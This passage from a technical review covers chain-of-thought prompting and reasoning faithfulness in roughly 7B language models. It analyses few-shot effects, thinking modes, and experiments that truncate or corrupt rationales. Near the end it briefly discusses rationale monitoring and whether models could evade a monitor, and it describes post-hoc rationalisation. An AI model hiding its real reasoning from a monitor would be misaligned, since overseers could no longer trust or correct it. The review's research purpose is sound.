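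Two further tests suggest that the examples had mainly been correcting the format. In the first, the researchers kept the faulty rule and replaced parts of each example with "xxx", starting with the question, then the reasoning as well, and finally the closing phrase. Accuracy fell at each stage but stayed above the zero-shot level until they replaced the closing phrase, so even examples with no reasoning helped. In the second, they used the corrected rule and scrambled the words of the examples or replaced half or all of them. In most settings this did not significantly lower the accuracy of the Qwen 2.5 models, so the examples were not what enabled those models to solve the problems.

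For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper reports how the errors on GSM8K overlapped, which gives the numbers of repaired and broken items:

| | Right with eight examples | Wrong with eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right with no examples | 1,045 | 91 |
| Wrong with no examples | 92 | 91 |

Accuracy was 86.1% without examples and 86.2% with them, a difference of one question. Adding the examples corrected 92 answers and made 91 others wrong, so the outcome changed on 14% of the test. Decoding was greedy, so random sampling did not cause these changes. With that many changes, the difference would have to be about 27 questions, or 2 percentage points, to reach the usual threshold for significance in McNemar's test. Many published comparisons of prompts for 7B models report smaller differences.

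Even with the corrected rule, examples made the older Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B significantly more accurate, while the newer and much smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B did best without any. Training therefore seems to matter more than size here. The researchers suggest that recent models have seen so much step-by-step reasoning in training that they no longer need a demonstration. If so, they should not need the phrase either, but this experiment cannot test that because every prompt included the request.

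### Predicting dementia from a medical record

On an unfamiliar task outside mathematics, examples can still help a recent 7B model even when asking for steps does not clearly help. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the probability that a patient would develop dementia within five years. The models received the patient's sex and a list of diagnoses and test results, each with the patient's age at the time. The researchers asked either for the number alone or for step-by-step reasoning followed by the number. They tested about 171 patients under seven decoding settings and averaged the results.

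They scored the models with ROC-AUC and PR-AUC. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who developed dementia received a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so guessing gives 0.5. PR-AUC is the average share of true cases among the patients flagged so far, going from highest to lowest predicted risk, so it depends heavily on who is at the top of the list.

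| Model | ROC-AUC, number only → steps first | PR-AUC, number only → steps first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.538 → 0.565 | 0.383 → 0.338 |
| Qwen3-8B, built-in reasoning on throughout | 0.566 → 0.561 | 0.399 → 0.364 |

The paper gives the Qwen 2.5 figures directly, and the Qwen3 figures follow from its averages over both models.

Writing out steps slightly improved Qwen 2.5 7B's overall ranking of patients by dementia risk but put more patients without dementia near the top. A clinic that could follow up only the highest-ranked patients would have been better off without the steps. The steps also made the model predict dementia more often. At a cutoff of 50%, it identified 0.5% of the true cases without the steps and still only 6.7% with them.

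Su and colleagues report p-values of 0.041 for the rise in ROC-AUC and 0.017 for the fall in PR-AUC. These come from comparing the seven decoding settings, all run on the same patients, so they do not account for the uncertainty from having so few patients. If a fifth of the patients were cases, as in the full dataset, a single ROC-AUC near 0.55 would have a standard error of about 0.055, twice the gain. Testing both prompts on the same patients cancels some of that error, but the gain could easily disappear in another sample.

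Qwen3-8B reasoned under both prompts because the hosting service's reasoning feature was on, so the baseline "number only" prompt merely kept the reasoning out of the visible answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning barely changed ROC-AUC, as expected for a model that was already reasoning. But PR-AUC fell by nearly as much as it did for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the additional request may have done some harm.

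Five worked examples helped much more than the request for steps, raising the two models' average ROC-AUC from 0.563 to 0.648. With greedy decoding, Qwen3-8B's rationales also mentioned specific warning signs, such as delirium, more often. These examples seem to have supplied information about the task, whereas GSM8K examples show a recent model a kind of reasoning it has already practised.

Su and colleagues also trained the models on this task, and the results suggest why a rationale might lower accuracy. Qwen 2.5 7B reached a ROC-AUC of 0.738 when trained to write a rationale before its answer, 0.782 when trained on answers alone, and 0.814 when trained to write the same rationale after its answer. Dementia risk in these records depends on many weak signals, and a short rationale can mention only a few of them. However, fine-tuning differs from prompting, and the training rationales came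 from another model that was given the correct answers.

### Models with a thinking mode

Several recent small models let the user turn long reasoning on or off. One of them, Qwen3-8B, has 8.2 billion parameters according to Qwen, so it counts as a 7B model in this report. In thinking mode, it is also a reasoning model. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it reasons in a separate block before its reply unless the user adds a flag to the prompt or a developer inserts an empty block where the reasoning would go. Qwen first trained it on responses that larger Qwen3 models had written in both modes. Qwen then had it write its own responses and adjusted its word probabilities to match those of a larger model.

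The report gives these scores for Qwen3-8B, in percent:

| Test | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 87.4 | 97.4 |
| AIME 2024, harder competition mathematics | 29.1 | 76.0 |
| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | 26.7 | 84.8 |
| AutoLogi, logic puzzles | 76.5 | 89.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| MMLU-Redux, general knowledge | 79.5 | 87.5 |
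| IFEval, following instructions | 83.0 | 85.0 |

With thinking turned off, a model can still write out steps in its visible reply, and Qwen3-8B almost certainly did. Its score of 87.4% on MATH-500 would be extraordinary for a 7B model that had to answer at once, given that Qwen 2 7B scored 13.3% on MATH under that restriction. The 10-point gain therefore measures the advantage of long, trained reasoning over ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and it leaves out most of what a model gains by writing steps at all.

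On other tasks, models do answer directly when thinking is turned off. *BeDiscovER* (2025) tested Qwen3 models on understanding discourse, which includes recognising how one passage relates to another. On one of its datasets, Qwen3-8B's replies averaged about 2 tokens with thinking off, which leaves no room for a rationale. A baseline with thinking off can therefore consist of either direct answers or written-out reasoning, and readers can tell which only from the length of the replies.

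The large gains on AIME and ZebraLogic come from problems that require a long search, in which the model tries possibilities and discards them. The developers published these scores themselves and used slightly different sampling settings for the two modes, but neither fact is likely to explain a gap of 58 points on ZebraLogic. That gap is also larger than the modest logic gains of the 2023 and 2024 models. It shows how much a model of this size can gain from a rationale after the right training, though prompting alone may not achieve the same. *Thinking LLMs* (2024) found that a model made to write down thoughts before answering general requests initially did worse than one that responded directly, and overtook it only after several rounds of training that rewarded useful thoughts.

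Qwen reports that Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 successor to Qwen3-8B, scores 81.7% on GPQA-Diamond, almost 20 points above Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. Doubleword's *Qwen3.5 9B* page says the model reasons step by step by default and has a setting that turns this off. For users, that setting matters far more than whether the prompt contains "think step by step".

### Tokens, cutoffs and wording

Reasoning uses more tokens and makes the user wait longer, whether or not it improves the answer. On the dataset where Qwen3-8B replied in about 2 tokens without thinking, turning thinking on raised its score from 29.6 to 38.7 and its average length to about 1,212 tokens. On another dataset in *BeDiscovER*, turning thinking on lowered the score slightly, from 24.4 to 23.1.

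Length limits can still cut off long rationales, as they did with some in 2022. Qwen's tests allowed 32,768 tokens per response, and 38,912 for AIME, far more than many users would allow on modest hardware. Su and colleagues set a limit of 1,024 tokens, less than the average that Qwen3-8B needed for the discourse task. A limit that low can make reasoning seem to hurt performance when the model only ran out of tokens.

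Qwen3 has a partial remedy for this. When the reasoning reaches a length chosen by the user, the software stops it and inserts an instruction to give the solution now because time is limited. The model then answers from its reasoning so far. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* notes that the developers did not train this ability directly. The accuracy of their 235B model rose smoothly as they allowed more reasoning, but an 8B model may handle interruption less well.

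The wording of the request seems to matter less than it did in 2022, when shortening "Let's think step by step" to "Let's think" lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy on MultiArith by about 21 points. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, lists several alternatives, including "First, let's think about this logically" and a phrase that a language model generated. Sprague and colleagues measured 85.4% accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K with "Let's think step by step", and *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* implies 86.1% with "Please reason step by step". The gap is about nine questions, even though the two groups also used different software and rules for extracting answers.

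Two prompts with similar average accuracy can still differ on many individual questions, as the table of repaired and broken items shows. Rewording an instruction is a smaller change than adding eight examples, so it may affect fewer items, but a user who sees only one answer cannot tell whether a different prompt would change it. Asking again with a different prompt gives some indication. In the Llama 3.1 8B results, the prompts with and without examples gave different answers on at least the 183 questions that only one of them got right. Where the two answers agreed, at least 92% were correct, compared with 86% for either prompt alone.

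## Cutting short and corrupting the reasoning to see whether the answer changes

When researchers cut a 7B model's reasoning short or insert a mistake, the answer often changes, especially in arithmetic. These models therefore use the written steps at least some of the time. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the reasoning, or it may have corrected the mistake or filled in the missing steps.

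*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) set out the standard versions of these tests. The researchers ran them on a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model tuned to be a helpful assistant, using eight multiple-choice datasets. Prompted with "Let's think step by step", the model wrote 100 rationales for each question. The researchers then used a second prompt to ask for the single most likely answer and compared the probabilities of the option letters. The rationales averaged four sentences, each counted as one step.

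### Four ways to tamper with a rationale

In **early answering**, the researchers cut the rationale off after zero sentences, one, two, and so on, and ask the model for an answer each time. They record how often this answer matches the one the model gives after the complete rationale. If the answer is the same from the start, the rationale did not change it.

In the **inserted mistakes** test, a separate model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning so that it contains an error. The researchers delete everything after that sentence, and the tested model writes the rest and answers. In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The inserted sentence changed 24% to 20%. The model continued from there and got 6%, which was not among the options. It chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

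**Paraphrase** tests whether the exact wording carries hidden information that helps the model. A model that has not seen the question rewords the beginning of the rationale, and the tested model continues from there. The researchers did not paraphrase whole rationales because the last sentence usually states the answer.

The **filler text** test replaces the entire rationale with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest rationale for that question. Like the 2022 test with dots on LaMDA, it checks whether extra computation alone improves accuracy.

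Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged on nearly every dataset. Filler text did not raise accuracy on any dataset and slightly lowered it on some. The benefit of written steps therefore does not seem to come from information hidden in their exact wording or from extra computation, at least in this model.

### The area over the curve

Lanham and colleagues summarised early answering in one number per dataset. Suppose a model writes four-sentence rationales, with these invented results:

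| Share of the rationale kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as with the full rationale | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

Plotting the second row against the first and joining the points with straight lines gives a curve. The area under it is

0.25 × (0.40/2 + 0.50 + 0.70 + 0.90 + 1.00/2) = 0.70,

so the area over the curve is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. A higher number means that the answer depended more on the later text. Rationales of different lengths get separate curves, which the researchers average according to how common each length is. If 70% of the rationales have four sentences and the other 30% have two, with an area of 0.20, the result is 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.27.

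The area cannot get close to 1 on a multiple-choice test. If a model guessed among five options until it reached the last of four reasoning sentences, its guesses would still match its final answer 20% of the time, giving an area of 0.70.

The table shows the results for the 175B model, with the accuracy gain from written steps in percentage points.

| Dataset | Area, early answering | Area, inserted mistakes | Accuracy gain |
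|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The rationale changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science datasets.

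The LogiQA results show that a model can rely on its rationales without becoming more accurate. The accuracy gain is the number of answers that change from wrong to right minus the number that change from right to wrong, while reliance counts every changed answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another.

Inserting mistakes changed the answer more often than early answering did on every dataset, but the mistakes may not account for all of the difference. The model chose its words partly at random, so rewriting the rest of a rationale could change the answer even without an error. Regenerating the text from the same point without a mistake would show how often this happens.

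### Model size and answer bias

Lanham and colleagues then compared models from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save computation, they measured only how often a model gave the same answer with and without a rationale. The 13B model changed its answer more often than the 175B model on seven of the eight datasets, and more often than any other size on six. They concluded that larger models often produce less faithful reasoning because they can answer without it, and suspected that models below 13B were too weak to use reasoning at all.

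That conclusion came from one private family of models in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the comparison on three open families: Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B parameters, Google's FLAN models from 77 million to 20 billion, and Pythia research models from 70 million to 2.8 billion. The only 7B model among them was the chat version of Llama 2 7B.

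The smallest Pythia model shows how answer bias can distort the measure. It scored 100% on TruthfulQA when answering directly, because the dataset always lists the correct answer first and the model always chose A. When the researchers shuffled the options, its accuracy fell to 26%, but it still gave the same answer with and without a rationale on 99.2% of the questions. Its bias toward one letter produced this agreement, which looks like almost perfect post-hoc reasoning even though the model had no answer to justify.

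To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues first calculate *U*, the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without a rationale. They then have the model answer directly twice, with the options in a different order the second time, and calculate *N*, the share of questions on which it picks the same letter both times. The normalised score is

*U* / *N*.

A model that always chooses A has *U* = 1 and *N* = 1, so it scores 1. A model that follows the content of the options and keeps its answer on 80% of four-option questions has *U* = 0.8. Its letter stays the same after a shuffle only when its preferred option lands in the same position, so *N* is about 0.25 and the score is about 3.2. The raw measure makes the first model look less faithful (100% against 80%), but the normalised score reverses the order.

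The published tables give Llama 2 7B's raw scores when the answer options are in the same order under both prompts and when the order differs between prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Accuracy, direct → written steps | Same answer, same order | Same answer, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 29.9 → 27.6 | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| LogiQA | 34.4 → 33.6 | 51.3 | 44.6 |
| MMLU | 50.2 → 49.9 | 59.4 | 51.3 |
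| HellaSwag | 50.3 → 43.2 | 55.5 | 48.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 28.2 → 43.2 | 54.0 | 39.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 58.4 → 55.8 | 61.2 | 57.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.6 → 56.1 | 65.1 | 52.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.0 → 72.4 | 75.5 | 67.3 |

The accuracy figures are for the same-order condition. On AQuA, which has five options, reordering lowered agreement almost to the 20% expected from guessing, so most of the original agreement probably came from a preference for certain letters. On MMLU, the rationale changed about 41% of the answers but did not change accuracy.

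Llama 2 70B kept its answer more often than the 7B model on six of the eight datasets. Bentham and colleagues therefore infer that faithfulness in this family starts to decline at a size below 7B rather than at 13B. On addition problems, the 13B model changed its answers most often, but the family's three sizes are too few to show where the turning point is.

The normalised score also rises with accuracy. A straight-line fit accounts for 74% of the variation in the normalised score (R² = 0.74), but only 2.5% of the variation in the raw measure (R² = 0.025). Bentham and colleagues argue that a score so closely tied to accuracy is a poor measure of faithfulness, since getting more questions right does not in itself make a model's reasoning less faithful.

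Some of this correlation follows from arithmetic. Llama 2 70B answered 93% of ARC-Easy correctly without a rationale and 91% with one, so it must have given the same correct answer on at least 84% of the questions, whatever its rationales contributed. The normalisation strengthens the correlation, because an accurate model has to change its answer letter when the correct option moves, which lowers *N* and raises the score.

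The paper's first version, from February 2024, reported an R² of 0.91 and that reordering the options could lower the measure by 73 percentage points. Bentham and colleagues had obtained both figures by giving the direct and step-by-step prompts different option orders, so a changed answer could have come from either the rationale or the new order. After comments from reviewers, they kept the order the same for both prompts and divided by *N* instead. The current version reports the reordering method only in an appendix, where its R² is now 0.86.

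The published tables also contain a probable error. In the original option order, FLAN models with 77 million, 2.85 billion and 11.3 billion parameters have the same ARC-Easy scores to two decimal places. This doesn't affect the Llama 2 figures, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact correlation.

### Errors in a supplied solution

More recent 7B models are far more accurate at mathematics than Llama 2, so their reliance on written steps matters more. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models a correct and an altered version of the beginning of a GSM8K solution and asked them to finish each one. They used 100 problems for each type of alteration. The table gives accuracy in percent with the correct beginning, then with the altered one.

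| Alteration | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error, such as 9 × 4 = 15 | 96 → 61 | 98 → 69 |
| False equation attributed to the problem's author | 90 → 73 | 98 → 96 |
| Result converted to another unit | 87 → 80 | 95 → 89 |
| Steps removed, followed by "Therefore, the answer is:" | 92 → 89 | 96 → 86 |
| Irrelevant details added | 89 → 89 | 96 → 99 |

The 35-point drop for Llama 3.1 8B is statistically significant, although the published table does not mark it as such. The model got only 4 problems wrong with the correct beginning, so the error can have turned at most 4 wrong answers right. Even then, it would have turned 39 right answers wrong, and McNemar's statistic would be 35² / 43 = 28.5, far above the 3.8 needed for significance. The same calculation gives at least 25 for Ministral 8B.

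Both models therefore relied on the supplied arithmetic, but they solved well over half the problems despite the error. Larger models did better, and most stayed above 90%. When Gemini 3 Flash received a solution containing "40 − 7 = 89", it called the figure a typo and recalculated. Mistral Large recalculated without identifying the error, while GPT-4o-mini carried a wrong sum through to a wrong answer.

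The smaller effects are less certain. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy with correct beginnings ranged from 87% to 96% across the five sets of problems, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The unit results are also less certain because, as Aravindan and Kejriwal point out, many questions do not specify a unit. An answer in seconds may therefore be correct even when the reference answer is in minutes.

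Removing steps was also a weak test of early answering. Llama 3.1 8B got 89% right after "Therefore, the answer is:", compared with 18.5% when Sprague and colleagues made it answer GSM8K questions immediately. Either the partial reasoning it was given already contained most of the solution, or the model wrote out the missing steps anyway, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in a printed example.

The tested models had not written these solutions. They may rely on a supplied solution more than on their own because it comes from the user, or check it more closely because their task is to complete it. The results are therefore direct evidence of how models continue someone else's reasoning, but only indirect evidence about their own rationales.

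### Which steps matter most

A model's final answer can stay the same even when its confidence in it falls sharply. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured this change in confidence in three 7B models. They corrupted one step, deleted all the later ones and compared the model's resulting preference for the correct answer with its preference after the intact rationale.

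The measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Let *m* be the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong token. The loss of confidence is then

100 × (*m*(clean) − *m*(corrupted)) / |*m*(clean)|.

If the margin falls from 8 to 2, the loss is 75%, but the correct answer still leads. Only a loss above 100% puts a wrong token ahead. If the margin grows from 8 to 12, the loss is −50%. Ye and colleagues also divide margins by a model-specific constant to compare models, but this constant cancels out of the formula.

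Replies were capped at 10 to 30 tokens, so the models could not write out much new reasoning. The table shows the average loss for GSM8K and for PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems that use statements about invented categories, such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus."

| Model | GSM8K | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

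On arithmetic, corruption and deletion together removed almost all of the correct answer's lead for two of the models. On PrOntoQA, Llama 3.1 8B lost only about a fifth of that lead. The paper's text swaps the PrOntoQA figures for Llama and DeepSeek, but its two results tables agree with each other.

Ye and colleagues describe Gemma's negative score as post-hoc rationalisation, in which the reasoning only distracts the model from an answer it already has. But if Gemma had ignored the reasoning, its score would be close to zero. A change of more than half the margin means the reasoning had a large effect, in an unexpected direction. The corruption may have caused this by turning statements such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus" into "No wumpus is a zumpus". The added negation could push the model toward "False", raising its confidence wherever "False" was correct. Scoring true and false items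 separately would test this explanation.

On the third task, predicting the next closing bracket in a sequence, all three models had losses of less than 13%. Gemma's result is hard to interpret because the paper includes only items that the model answered correctly with the intact rationale, yet it reports 0% accuracy for Gemma on this task.

The paper's main claim is that steps stop mattering after a "reasoning horizon" about 70% to 85% of the way through a rationale. The horizon is the step, excluding the first, where corruption causes the largest average loss.

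| Task (number of steps) | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (8) | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Brackets (12) | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| PrOntoQA (16) | 16 | 16 | 11 |

Only three of these nine positions fall between 70% and 85%. For DeepSeek and Llama on PrOntoQA, the last step had the largest effect, so there were no later steps that could show a smaller one. On GSM8K, the effect did drop to near zero after DeepSeek's peak. But shorter solutions have no seventh or eighth step, so the averages for late steps may come from different problems than the averages for early ones.

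Deleting the later steps also makes the results hard to interpret, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. A small loss at step 6 may mean that step 6 had little influence, or that the first five steps already contained enough to answer. Changing one step and leaving the others in place would be a better test of its influence. The present results do not justify Ye and colleagues' suggestion that users might cut off the last 15% to 30% of a rationale.

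### Fine-tuning

It is unclear whether fine-tuning makes an 8B model rely more or less on its rationale. Lanham and colleagues suggest that base models may depend more on what they have written, because they are trained to produce plausible continuations, while training on human ratings rewards the overall quality of a response. They did not test this idea, and their experiments on reliance used models trained with human ratings.

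The newer studies do not settle the question either. Aravindan and Kejriwal did not separate the effect of training from other differences between models. On PrOntoQA, DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3.1 8B differ greatly in how much they rely on their reasoning, but they also have different developers, training data and sizes. A proper test would run early answering on the same 8B model before and after fine-tuning.

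Such a test would also have to account for accuracy. If fine-tuning teaches the model to solve more questions without a rationale, its answers with and without one will match more often. The researchers could reduce this problem by comparing only questions that the model gets wrong without a rationale both before and after training.

### Ignored or recomputed

If an experimenter changes 84 to 94 in the bakery example and the model still answers 34, it may have ignored the line, silently recomputed it, or corrected the error in the text that followed, as Gemini 3 Flash did. In the last two cases, the model might still have relied on the original line.

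If the model has to answer immediately after the changed line, it can't correct the error in writing, but it could still correct it silently. A silent correction is more plausible when the model can solve the same problem without a rationale, because it could then have recomputed the changed step. Llama 3.1 8B can rarely solve GSM8K problems directly, so when it recovered from the arithmetic errors in *Fragile Thoughts*, it probably corrected them in writing, with help from the correct steps it had received.

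A changed answer can also be ambiguous, because added text can change the answer without the model following the step it supplies. In one problem, a person starts with 30 squats and does 5 more each day. Ministral 8B received a correct partial solution followed by the claim that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. The model answered 60 instead of 45, but it did not use that equation. It reinterpreted the problem so that the daily increase itself grew by 5.

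The specific wrong answer is therefore better evidence than a drop in accuracy. In the bakery example, an answer of 44 suggests that the model used the changed line, whereas 36 might only mean that the change confused it. Researchers can make this comparison for each edit in tasks where they know every intermediate state.

Reliance is only one part of faithfulness, since a rationale the model relies on can still leave out a hint that influenced the answer. Lanham and colleagues point out that a rationale can also be faithful without reliance. A model may settle on an easy answer before writing anything and then accurately describe how it got there, and the early answering test would classify that rationale as post-hoc.

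## Editing one step in a task where every state is known

When 7B models can track a puzzle about swapping boxes, a single wrong step in the written solution usually leads them to the answer that step implies. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) uses this puzzle because a program can compute every intermediate state and the result of every edit. This lets an experimenter distinguish a model that followed the altered step from one that was confused by it.

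### Tracking four boxes

Four numbered boxes hold the letters A to D. The prompt gives the starting arrangement and a list of 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 or 24 swaps. The model writes the full arrangement after each swap and then the final answer. Xin generated 300 problems of each length, 1,800 in total. Xin also asked each model for the final arrangement with no written steps.

In the edited version, the prompt supplies the first few steps of a solution, the last of which shows a wrong arrangement, and the model continues from there. The wrong arrangement still contains each letter once, so it doesn't look odd on its own. The table traces one example.

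| Step | Correct solution | Solution that follows the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| 1. Swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| 2. Swap boxes 3 and 4 | B A D C | C A D B (edited) |
| 3. Swap boxes 1 and 3 | D A B C | D A C B |
| 4. Swap boxes 2 and 4 | D C B A | D B C A |

A model **follows the edit** if its remaining steps and answer match what the remaining swaps produce from the wrong arrangement, here D B C A. It **repairs** the edit if it returns to the correct states and answers D C B A. Xin counts other readable answers as wrong and puts unreadable output in a separate category. The **follows-edit rate** is the share of all edited problems on which the model follows the edit.

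**Prefix accuracy** measures the model's ability as the share of problems on which its unedited steps are correct up to the point of the edit.

The paper's abstract describes the edit as a change to the model's own rationale, but according to the method section, the prompt supplies the steps. The difference matters less here than it did for the supplied solutions in *Fragile Thoughts*, because each line has only one correct form. If a model's own steps were correct up to the edit, it had already written the same states that the prompt supplied.

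### Results for the 7B models

Xin tested 25 open models, from Qwen3 0.6B to Qwen3 14B. Four of them bear most directly on 7B models. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Prefix accuracy | Follows edit | Follows edit, correct prefix only | Repairs edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 88.8 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 97.9 | 93.4 | 93.4 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 85.2 | 72.5 | 75.8 | 2 |
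| OLMo 2 7B, final release | 19.8 | 12.8 | 30.3 | 6 |

"Post-trained" means the developer trained the base model further, which includes instruction tuning. The correct-prefix column covers only problems where the model's own steps were all correct before the edit.

Llama 3.1 8B followed fewer edits than Qwen3-8B, but it also rarely repaired them. In 13% of cases its output contained no readable answer, and in 12% it reached another wrong arrangement. About 83% of its readable answers followed the edit.

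OLMo 2 7B gave some other wrong answer on 75% of the edited problems because it could seldom carry out the swaps, so its low rate does not show that it ignored the steps. Even the 30.3% in the last comparison comes from only 356 problems.

Without written steps, the models scored close to chance on problems with more than two swaps. With 24 possible arrangements, random guessing is right 4.2% of the time. On problems with four or more swaps, Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.7% and post-trained Qwen3-8B scored 5.1%. The average was 4.1% across the 12 Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with a prefix accuracy of at least 50%. With written steps, Llama 3.1 8B still solved 42.0% of the 24-swap problems, and Qwen3-8B 69.3%.

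Every problem has an even number of swaps, so only 12 of the 24 arrangements can be reached from a given start. Guessing among those would get 8.3% right, but none of the 12 models averaged more than 5.2% when answering directly. On two-swap problems, however, Llama 3.1 8B reached 27.0% and Qwen3-8B 44.7%, so both could sometimes combine two swaps without writing out the steps.

### Separating reliance from ability

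Across all 25 models, the follows-edit rate and prefix accuracy have a correlation of 0.99. Size matters less than ability; for example, post-trained Qwen3-1.7B tracked the boxes better than Llama 3.1 8B and followed more edits (85.4%).

Within the Qwen3 family, the follows-edit rate rises from 16–18% at 0.6B to 97–100% at 14B. Xin fits this rise with the curve

*y* = *ℓ* + (1 − *ℓ*) / (1 + exp(−*a*(log₁₀ *N* − *b*))),

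where *N* is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary. The constant *ℓ* is the lowest rate the curve can reach, *a* sets its steepness and 10^*b* is its midpoint. The fitted floor is zero, so a Qwen3 model with about 1.07 billion such parameters would follow half of the edits. The curve explains 89% of the variation among the ten Qwen3 models, but less (74%) when Xin pools three families, because the families reach the same ability at different sizes.

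With a correlation this close to 1, the measure may be tracking ability, which is the same doubt Bentham and colleagues had about their normalised score. A model that makes mistakes with swaps can't follow an edit correctly, however much it relies on the written state.

Xin addresses this by counting only problems on which the model's own prefix was correct. Among the 12 more capable models, the follows-edit rate still rises with size (rank correlation 0.80, p = 0.002). Xin concludes that larger models rely on their steps more, even when equally correct.

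That conclusion goes too far, because a correct prefix says nothing about the swaps that come after the edit. Let *r* be the probability that a model continues from the edited state, *p* the probability that it carries out each later swap correctly, and *j* the number of swaps left. If mistakes are independent, then

follows-edit rate = *r* × *p*^*j*.

Llama 3.1 8B's score of 42.0% on 24-swap problems implies a per-swap accuracy *p* of about 0.965, since 0.965²⁴ is roughly 0.42. If the model relied completely on the edited state (*r* = 1), it would follow the edit through the ten remaining swaps only about 70% of the time. Its observed rate of 75.8% may reflect complete reliance with ordinary errors in the remaining swaps, and the smaller models' lower rates may have the same cause. A better control would start each model from a correct state at the same point and measure how often it completes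 the remaining swaps correctly.

Comparing base and post-trained models is more informative because it holds the family and size constant. With a correct prefix, the two versions of Qwen3-8B followed 93.4% and 94.1% of the edits. The gap was also less than 3 points at 4B and 14B. It was large only at 1.7B, where the base model followed 58.3% of the edits and the post-trained model followed 86.1%. The 1.7B base model was also much worse at tracking the boxes.

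This is close to the before-and-after test that earlier work on fine-tuning lacked, and it gives no sign that post-training weakens reliance. But both versions of the 8B model were near the maximum, and neither could solve the longer problems any other way. Post-training could still weaken reliance where it teaches a model to answer questions directly.

### Needing the steps and using them

Xin's trend seems to contradict the finding by Lanham and colleagues that larger models rely less on their rationales. They also found that answers changed less on easier addition problems than on harder ones, which suggests an explanation. A model that can compute the answer without writing anything may not need the rationale, but when a task takes more steps than the model can perform internally, the answer has to depend on what it writes.

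Xin links this to an argument by Emmons and colleagues (2025) about monitoring, in which a person or program reads a model's rationale to catch bad behaviour. According to Xin, they argue that models struggle to evade a monitor when they need to write a rationale to do the task.

The box puzzle contains both situations. Qwen3-14B got nearly every problem right with written steps, so its answers with and without steps agree about as often as its direct answers are correct, which is 58% of the time on two-swap problems and 4% on longer ones. The smallest post-trained Qwen3 got only 9% of the two-swap problems right without steps. By the measure Lanham and colleagues used, larger models would therefore probably appear to rely less on written steps for two-swap problems. On longer problems, models of every size needed the steps.

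This explanation does not predict how rarely the models repaired edits on problems they could solve without any steps. Qwen3-14B followed 99.6% of the edits, so there were at most eight it did not follow. Even if all eight were on two-swap problems, it followed at least 97% of the edits on those problems, more than half of which it could solve with no steps. Qwen3-8B repaired fewer than 27 edited problems in total, so it repaired fewer than 9% of the 300 two-swap problems, although it could solve 44.7% of them directly.

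So a model can use written steps that it doesn't need. Lanham and colleagues measured whether the answer would have been the same without a rationale, and Xin measured whether a rationale controls the answer when one is present. On the same problem, a large model can appear not to rely on its rationale by the first measure but to rely on it heavily by the second.

The longer problems also gave models some chance to repair the edit. A model could recover without silently redoing every swap from the start, which Xin says is necessary, because the last correct arrangement is still in the text, one line above the wrong one. In the example, a model could apply the second and third swaps to B A C D and write D A B C. This requires combining two swaps in one step, which Qwen3-8B can do almost half the time on the shortest problems. Instead, it seems to continue from the latest line almost automatically.

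Models recovered far more often from the arithmetic errors in *Fragile Thoughts*. Xin's explanation is that an arithmetic error contradicts information in the question, so the model can recompute the quantity. The format probably matters too. A model continuing a solution to a word problem can write "wait, that should be 36", while the box puzzle calls for one arrangement per line, with no obvious place for a correction.

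### What theory says about unwritten computation

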